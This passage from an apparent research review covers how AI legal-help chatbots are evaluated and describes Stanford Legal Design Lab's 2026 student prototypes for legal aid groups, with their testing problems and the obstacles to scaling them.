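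The study's 46 members of the public and 21 professionals were enough to identify things people care about, but too few to determine precisely how much each should count. Hagan's 2026 class later found that experts do not always agree on what a good answer is. AI companies have since replaced the models whose answers were rated, so the ratings are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots make mistakes. The criteria should last longer, because a tenant needs the right form and deadline whichever model supplies them. The study collected opinions and ratings but did not follow people's cases, so it cannot show whether answers that score well lead to better results in court.

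### Checking the law behind an answer

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to pay much more attention to legal sources. They argue that a legal answer should be judged by whether the law supports each claim that could change what a person does. The source has to exist, support the claim, apply to the person's situation, be current and carry as much authority as the answer implies.

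Their main example is a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot could say yes and cite a real rule that gives 30 days in ordinary civil cases. But another part of the same rule gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The answer would pass a check that the citation is real and on topic, yet someone who read it on day 40 might give up on an appeal they could still file.

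This is consistent with Hagan's finding about citations. Her participants ranked what an answer should contain, while Taranukhin and Shwartz are concerned with what an evaluator should check. An evaluator could trace the deadline to the rule even if the chatbot left the citation out of its answer to a tenant. Taranukhin and Shwartz also share Hagan's dislike of blanket refusals, because a chatbot that refuses to answer withholds information the law would support.

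The disagreement is about precision. Under their proposed scoring, an answer to a high-risk question that presents an unsupported deadline as settled law would get zero for how it handled the question, however practical its other advice. This is the better rule for deadlines, and Hagan's own finding about procedural errors supports it. But their pilot offers little evidence about real chatbots, because they wrote the 18 answers themselves, in response to six questions designed to expose such failures. The results show that their labels can identify the problem, but not how common it is.

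Users are unlikely to catch these mistakes themselves. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) analysed 153 accounts on Reddit of people using AI for legal advice, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several AI models, and some asked a Reddit community to look at the advice before they acted on it. Most accounts mentioned no checking. Owens and colleagues conclude that people act on AI advice because it sounds like a lawyer's and reassures them.

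People can check an answer without mentioning it on Reddit, so the true share who check is probably higher. But these people had real legal problems, unlike Hagan's interviewees, and the result fits what her students saw. It also strengthens the case for having experts check the law behind a chatbot's answers, since citations will not protect people who never look at them.

The questions that evaluators use matter too. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, criticise LegalBench and other legal benchmarks for using questions that legal experts have already tidied up. People without lawyers may bury the important fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. A high benchmark score may therefore show that a model would be useful to a lawyer, but not that it would help someone without one.

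To illustrate this, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from a law exam benchmark and added typos or irrelevant sentences about beautiful scenery. Three small OpenAI models generally did worse, and their ranking changed. The models were already old by 2026, and few people make a typo every two to four words, so the experiment is weak evidence of how current chatbots cope with ordinary users. Their criticism of the questions is more convincing than the experiment. Learned Hands at least began with people's own stories, and Hagan's 2023 criteria included whether an answer asks for missing facts, though this is not among the four main criteria in her later rubric. If someone types only "renters rights", a chatbot has to ask where they live and what has happened before it can give them a reliable deadline.

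## AI tools built with legal aid groups

Students in Hagan's course AI for Legal Help, which the lab has taught every year since 2023, now build tools for legal aid groups. The course began with interviews about the chatbots Hagan had studied in her research on legal answers, which technology companies had already built. In May 2024 Hagan told Poggio she had little doubt that AI might improve how ordinary people fare in court, provided lawyers and engineers worked directly with the people who handle these problems every day.

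In 2024–25 Hagan's students worked with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California. Its hotline served 9,000 to 10,000 clients a year, but an estimated 15,000 more calls never got through. The students first tried an AI phone agent with a script of more than 100 questions, which people found tedious. One team then switched to a narrower task, drafting letters for tenants with disabilities who need an exception from their landlord, such as permission to keep a service dog. After staff screened a tenant, a chatbot would ask about the request and draft the letter for a lawyer to check.

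Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) projects from a prototype that the tool would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client. This estimate may be too high because it is based on a lawyer needing two or three hours to write a letter from scratch. The legal aid group that worked on these letters with the 2026 class put the time at 30 to 60 minutes.

The lab also found money to build tools outside the classroom. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Stanford University* (2024), lists a November 2024 commitment of $1,554,216 over 21 months. In Stanford Law School's *Empowering Legal Aid*, the lab promised four prototype "co-pilots", AI assistants for legal aid staff. Two were for eviction defence, with the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles, and two for re-entry debt, with Legal Aid Services of Oklahoma. Re-entry debt is the fines, fees and restitution that people owe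 after a criminal case, and it can keep them from getting a job or a home. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Justice AI Co-Pilots* describes a plan to start with low-risk tasks where AI could help most, and to publish evaluations that other groups could learn from.

### The 2026 class

From January to June 2026, five student teams worked with three legal aid groups. Hagan and Al Haider (2026), in *AI for Legal Help 2026 Class Report*, write that none of the tools was ready for wide release by summer. The teams worked on:

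- a phone system that interviews callers to a housing hotline in English or Spanish and enters their answers in the group's case records
- a chatbot that interviews tenants with disabilities and drafts letters to their landlords
- a checker that helps volunteers find legal defects in eviction notices
- a tool that helps tenants who lost by default ask the court to reopen the case
- a screener that helps lawyers work out which charges on an Oklahoma criminal record a client is eligible to clear

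Most of the students had never built an AI tool. They used Replit, a platform that writes software from plain-language instructions, and every team had a clickable prototype online within weeks. Because the prototypes were so quick to build, the students spent most of their time evaluating them.

Hagan and Al Haider gave the teams five tests of whether a tool was ready for a pilot, a limited trial with real clients:

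| Test | What the team has to show |
|---|---|
| Performance | The tool gets the right answer when checked against expert-reviewed cases, and its error rate is known |
| Usability | The intended users can finish the task, whatever their language or literacy |
| Oversight and safety | A person controls every decision that could harm someone, and the tool fails safely |
| Adoption | The organisation can staff the tool and fit it into its work |
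| Sustainability | The tool stays accurate after its builders leave, and legal staff can update it |

They suggest that a tool should pass the first three before it is used on real cases and the last two before it becomes a regular part of the work. One team instead tested several things at once, found an error in its legal rules during usability testing, and lost about two weeks repeating its accuracy tests.

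The new tests go beyond Hagan's older standard of useful, usable and engaging by also covering whether someone will run the design. The Nairobi escort service failed for lack of someone to run it. The teams scored lowest on sustainability. The letter team had not worked out what its chatbot would cost to run. Another team assumed for two quarters that its main contact could approve a pilot, then learned that the decision belonged to someone who had not taken part. Each team's draft pilot plan included measures of success, but a tool could pass all five tests without anyone knowing whether it helped clients keep their homes.

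### Checking an eviction notice

A landlord who plans to sue for eviction first sends a warning, such as a three-day notice. If details in the notice are missing, wrong or inconsistent, the tenant may have a defence and even get the lawsuit dismissed. The landlord can often correct the notice and start again, but the tenant gains time to find money, advice or another home. Volunteers at a busy court clinic can easily miss these defects.

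The students' first checker searched each notice for patterns they had specified in advance. This forced them to write down every defect and kept client data off outside companies' systems, but the checker's accuracy stalled at around 20 percent, clearly too low for a volunteer to rely on. Hagan and Al Haider do not separate missed defects from false alarms, so readers can learn little from the figure about how the checker failed.

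The team then tried a large language model with strict instructions for each defect. The instructions named the statute and the exact conditions that should and should not raise a flag. The model also had to quote the words in the notice that supported its finding. The checker recorded its reasons for clearing a notice as well as for flagging one. A tenant can lose a defence if the checker misses a defect, and a lawyer who saw only the flags would have no reason to look for it.

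A reader can quickly check an exact quotation against the notice. This check confirms that the words are there, but not that the model has applied the law to them correctly, and it helps less when the defect is something the landlord left out. Hagan and Al Haider call this version promising but give no accuracy figure for it.

The team also had trouble deciding what counted as a right answer. Two experienced reviewers labelled the same set of made-up notices, and they disagreed with each other about as much as either disagreed with the model. Neither reviewer's labels could therefore serve as the answer key. Experts would first have to discuss the disputed notices and settle the answers, since a better model would not solve this problem. The similar levels of disagreement do not show that the model was as good as an expert, because all three could have been wrong in different places.

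That disagreement also weakens one of the class's main arguments for human review. In the first version of its report, the class argued that a tool with 70 percent accuracy is safer than one with 95 percent accuracy if a lawyer must approve the first tool's output and no one checks the second's. The percentages are illustrative. On 100 notices, the first tool would make 30 mistakes and the second five. The lawyer would have to catch more than 25 of the 30, without adding any, for the reviewed tool to leave fewer mistakes. A careful lawyer might do that, but two reviewers who often disagree cannot both be catching nearly all the mistakes.

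The same version rates a 70 percent accurate tool that takes five minutes, plus five for a lawyer's review, above a 90 percent accurate one that takes 20 minutes. In what appears to be a later version, Hagan and Al Haider drop the comparison of times and say only that the reviewed 70 percent tool "might ultimately be safer", a softer claim that fits the evidence better.

The students also learned late that the notice was the wrong place to start. The checker's findings feed into the tenant's answer to the lawsuit, and most of the possible defences come from talking to the tenant rather than from the notice. The students had skipped much of the discovery step in Hagan's design process. Hagan and Al Haider concede that the teaching staff contributed to the mistake by defining the task so tightly before the class began.

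### A phone line that cannot turn callers away

The eviction team could favour speed because a lawyer would see the result before anyone acted on it. An early prototype for the phone line could tell callers at the end of the interview that they did not qualify for help. A mistake would send away an eligible tenant before staff had looked at the case.

The students changed the system so that it no longer rejects anyone, but marks a caller as possibly ineligible and leaves the decision to a person. They had also found that callers who sensed a rejection coming would start giving false answers to qualify, so the change should make the information more reliable too. However, the hotline already had too few staff, and they must now review every doubtful case. The system would still save them time if it handled the long interview well.

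The legal aid group's own paralegals tested the system and found that the Spanish version broke down, that the system sent some cases to the wrong place, and that it rejected a caller too early. Earlier tests with invented callers and with other students had caught none of these problems. The student team concluded that it should have brought in a real tester by the third week.

They also changed how they scored the system. Their first rubric averaged everything, so a pleasant voice could partly make up for turning away an eligible caller. In the revised approach, the system fails if it makes certain mistakes, however well it does on the rest.

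### Why projects stall

In *Why Legal Help AI R+D Gets Stuck*, published in early 2026, Hagan argued that weak AI models were not the main reason legal aid projects took so long. She listed ten obstacles. Four come from legal aid groups' obligations to protect confidential information, check for conflicts of interest, verify clients' incomes, and comply with privacy laws and technology contracts. Another four concern knowledge and data. Court records are hard for software to reach, people's problems rarely fit one legal category, nobody has documented the unusual cases, and much of what good lawyers know is not written down. The last two are that frontline staff wait for technologists instead of leading projects themselves, and that leaders demand near-perfect accuracy before allowing a pilot.

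The list comes from conversations with colleagues and from the lab's own projects, so it cannot show how often each obstacle stops a project or which ones harm projects most. But the 2026 class ran into several of them. Privacy rules prevented the students from using most real client documents, and inventing realistic ones was slow and difficult. The students had expected the lawyers to give them standards for a good result, but the lawyers had none in writing, so the students spent hours eliciting them case by case. Several teams could move only as fast as their partners could review test cases.

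Hagan wants legal aid groups to share the work of building AI tools. The lab's annual summit on AI and access to justice brings their leaders together with technology companies, funders and researchers. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI+A2J 2025 Summit Takeaways* warns of fragile, costly local tools if everyone starts from scratch. Hagan also helps coordinate a group of legal aid technology teams from West Virginia, Ohio, Texas, Oregon, Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. LawSites' *At the Legal Services Corporation's Innovation Conference, Talk of 'Radical Collaboration'* (2026) reports that the teams test tools on shared data, try them with real users and publish what they learn.

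One of their tools, at Ohio Legal Help, deals with getting a driver's licence back. Matthew Keister, the organisation's product manager, described lessons that would apply to any tool that reads documents. For example, the software has to detect which way up a scanned page is, and its designers have to stop the AI from inventing dates. Such lessons are worth sharing because there is little money for relearning them. The Legal Services Corporation, the largest national funder of civil legal aid, gives out only about $5 million a year in technology grants.

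The teams publish their work on JusticeBench, the lab's online collection of AI projects, datasets and evaluation tools. The site also includes a list of legal help tasks that Hagan presented at JURIX in December 2025. Evaluators can use the list to test a system on specific tasks, such as explaining a court notice or calculating a deadline, rather than on legal help in general.

JusticeBench is now part of the Legal Help Commons, which adds designs, guides and working groups for people who are ready to build. Each 2026 class project is due to have a package there that explains what the tool must do, what standard it must meet before a pilot and how the original version performed, and that includes test cases. Other groups will be able to request the code under licence. The lab labels each part as ready, drafted or not yet started, which should stop people from mistaking a plan for a finished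 product.

The same software for removing names from court papers could work in many states, and so could a good set of test notices for a common type of defect. Sharing would probably help less with lawyers' unwritten knowledge. Hagan says this knowledge varies with the judge and the courthouse, so local experts would still have to supply and check much of it, and their time was already the bottleneck for several student teams.

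Some groups may also have more pressing technology problems. At the conference where Hagan spoke, the law firm DLA Piper said it had offered its legal aid partners training in the latest AI, but they asked for help with the software they already had.

### How good is good enough?

Hagan calls the demand for near-perfect accuracy a "perfection trap". Leaders may reject a tool because it sometimes fails, even though human legal teams also make mistakes and many of the people it would serve now get no help or rely on Reddit or a general chatbot. She wants leaders to compare a tool with the help people actually receive.

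The student team that worked on reopening default judgments was more cautious. Its tool was meant for tenants who might be days from a lockout and might have learned of the lawsuit only when the sheriff warned them. The team used the AI only to turn a tenant's story into a clear sworn statement, and took all the legal arguments and citations from templates that lawyers had reviewed. Even so, tests showed that people under stress tended to trust polished text too readily, and that people without legal training could not tell whether the statement was good enough. So the students turned the public app into a tool for trained staff. They concluded that being "better than nothing" can justify building a tool, but not releasing it without supervision when its failures are predictable.

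These positions are partly compatible, because Hagan is mainly complaining about blocked pilots and the students were objecting to unsupervised release. She would also require near-perfect accuracy for calculating a deadline or spotting that someone is in danger, but accept less for explaining a field on a form or finding a local service if a person is available to help. This is stricter than her 2024 example of a useful answer, which told tenants they often had seven days to respond. Under her newer approach, a sworn statement about a missed lawsuit would clearly need a lawyer's supervision, while a list of local services might not.

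Sorting tasks by risk is sensible but can be hard, as the class showed. The letter chatbot originally let tenants choose how long to give the landlord to respond. The students treated this as a preference until distressed testers demanded that the landlord make changes within 24 hours, and the legal aid group explained that setting the period was a legal decision. The students then removed the choice.

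Supervision can also fail. In a long conversation, the same chatbot could lose a request the tenant had made early on, such as permission for an emotional support animal, and still produce a fluent, professional letter. A lawyer who read only the letter would not know anything was missing. The students' fix was to save each important fact as the tenant gave it and write the letter from that record. They also decided that someone should review the conversations, which would make checking safer but slower.

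If every risky task needs a lawyer, lawyers' review time limits how many people the tools can help. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *New Tech-Powered Ways to Get People Legal Help* accepts this limit but predicts that lawyers will be able to help many more people than they do now. The essay describes a rural office where AI interviews tenants and drafts their court papers before a monthly clinic, allowing the clinic to serve 70 people instead of 15. The office and the numbers are fictional, and a pilot would have to test whether a lawyer could safely review papers that fast.

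Hagan's risk levels also don't set an acceptable error rate. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Scaling Justice* (2026), Claudia Johnson of Western Washington University asks what rate is acceptable when users are vulnerable, and reminds organisations of their duty of care. They could start with Hagan's comparison with existing help, but someone has to measure the quality of that help first. Hagan also suggests insurance to compensate people harmed by a tool, though money could make up for a lost fee more easily than for a lost home.

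### Why pilots rarely spread

A good pilot may still end when its grant runs out. In early 2023 Hagan interviewed eleven legal aid lawyers, funders, court reformers, technologists and researchers for a working paper, *Paths Toward Access to Justice at Scale*. She asked whether they had a theory of change, meaning an explanation of how a project would lead to lasting reform, and had them score each of nine such theories out of seven. Hagan's *Why the Access to Justice Field Needs Better Theories of Change* reports that few had ever had to state one. Successful projects usually depended on one committed person and collapsed when that person left. Reformers were also reluctant to press the courts, because they needed the courts' cooperation.

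The interviewees gave their lowest average rating, 4.2, to the field's usual approach of teaching leaders about best practices and hoping they act. They rated social movements highest, at 6.2, but thought these were the hardest to achieve. The ratings come from only eleven people, so they reflect experienced opinion and are not evidence of what works.

They still raise an awkward question about Hagan's own strategy, since summits, guides and case studies mostly teach people about best practices. The Commons offers more, because a group can reuse its code and test cases, and the seven-state teams have committed to working together. But it gives a reluctant court or legal aid director little reason to adopt a tool. Hagan suggests that AI itself could add some pressure, because a court that declined to use an effective tool would have to justify that decision. This pressure depends on showing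 that the tool is effective.

Her interviewees also complained that the field had no agreed way to measure its results. In *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology*, Tashea (2026) argues that justice technology needs better evidence to improve its results, attract lasting investment and support credible reforms. No independent evaluation of the lab's AI tools appears to exist yet. LawSites describes the seven-state teams' work but does not assess the results, and the findings about the 2026 prototypes come from the class's instructors and the students who built them.
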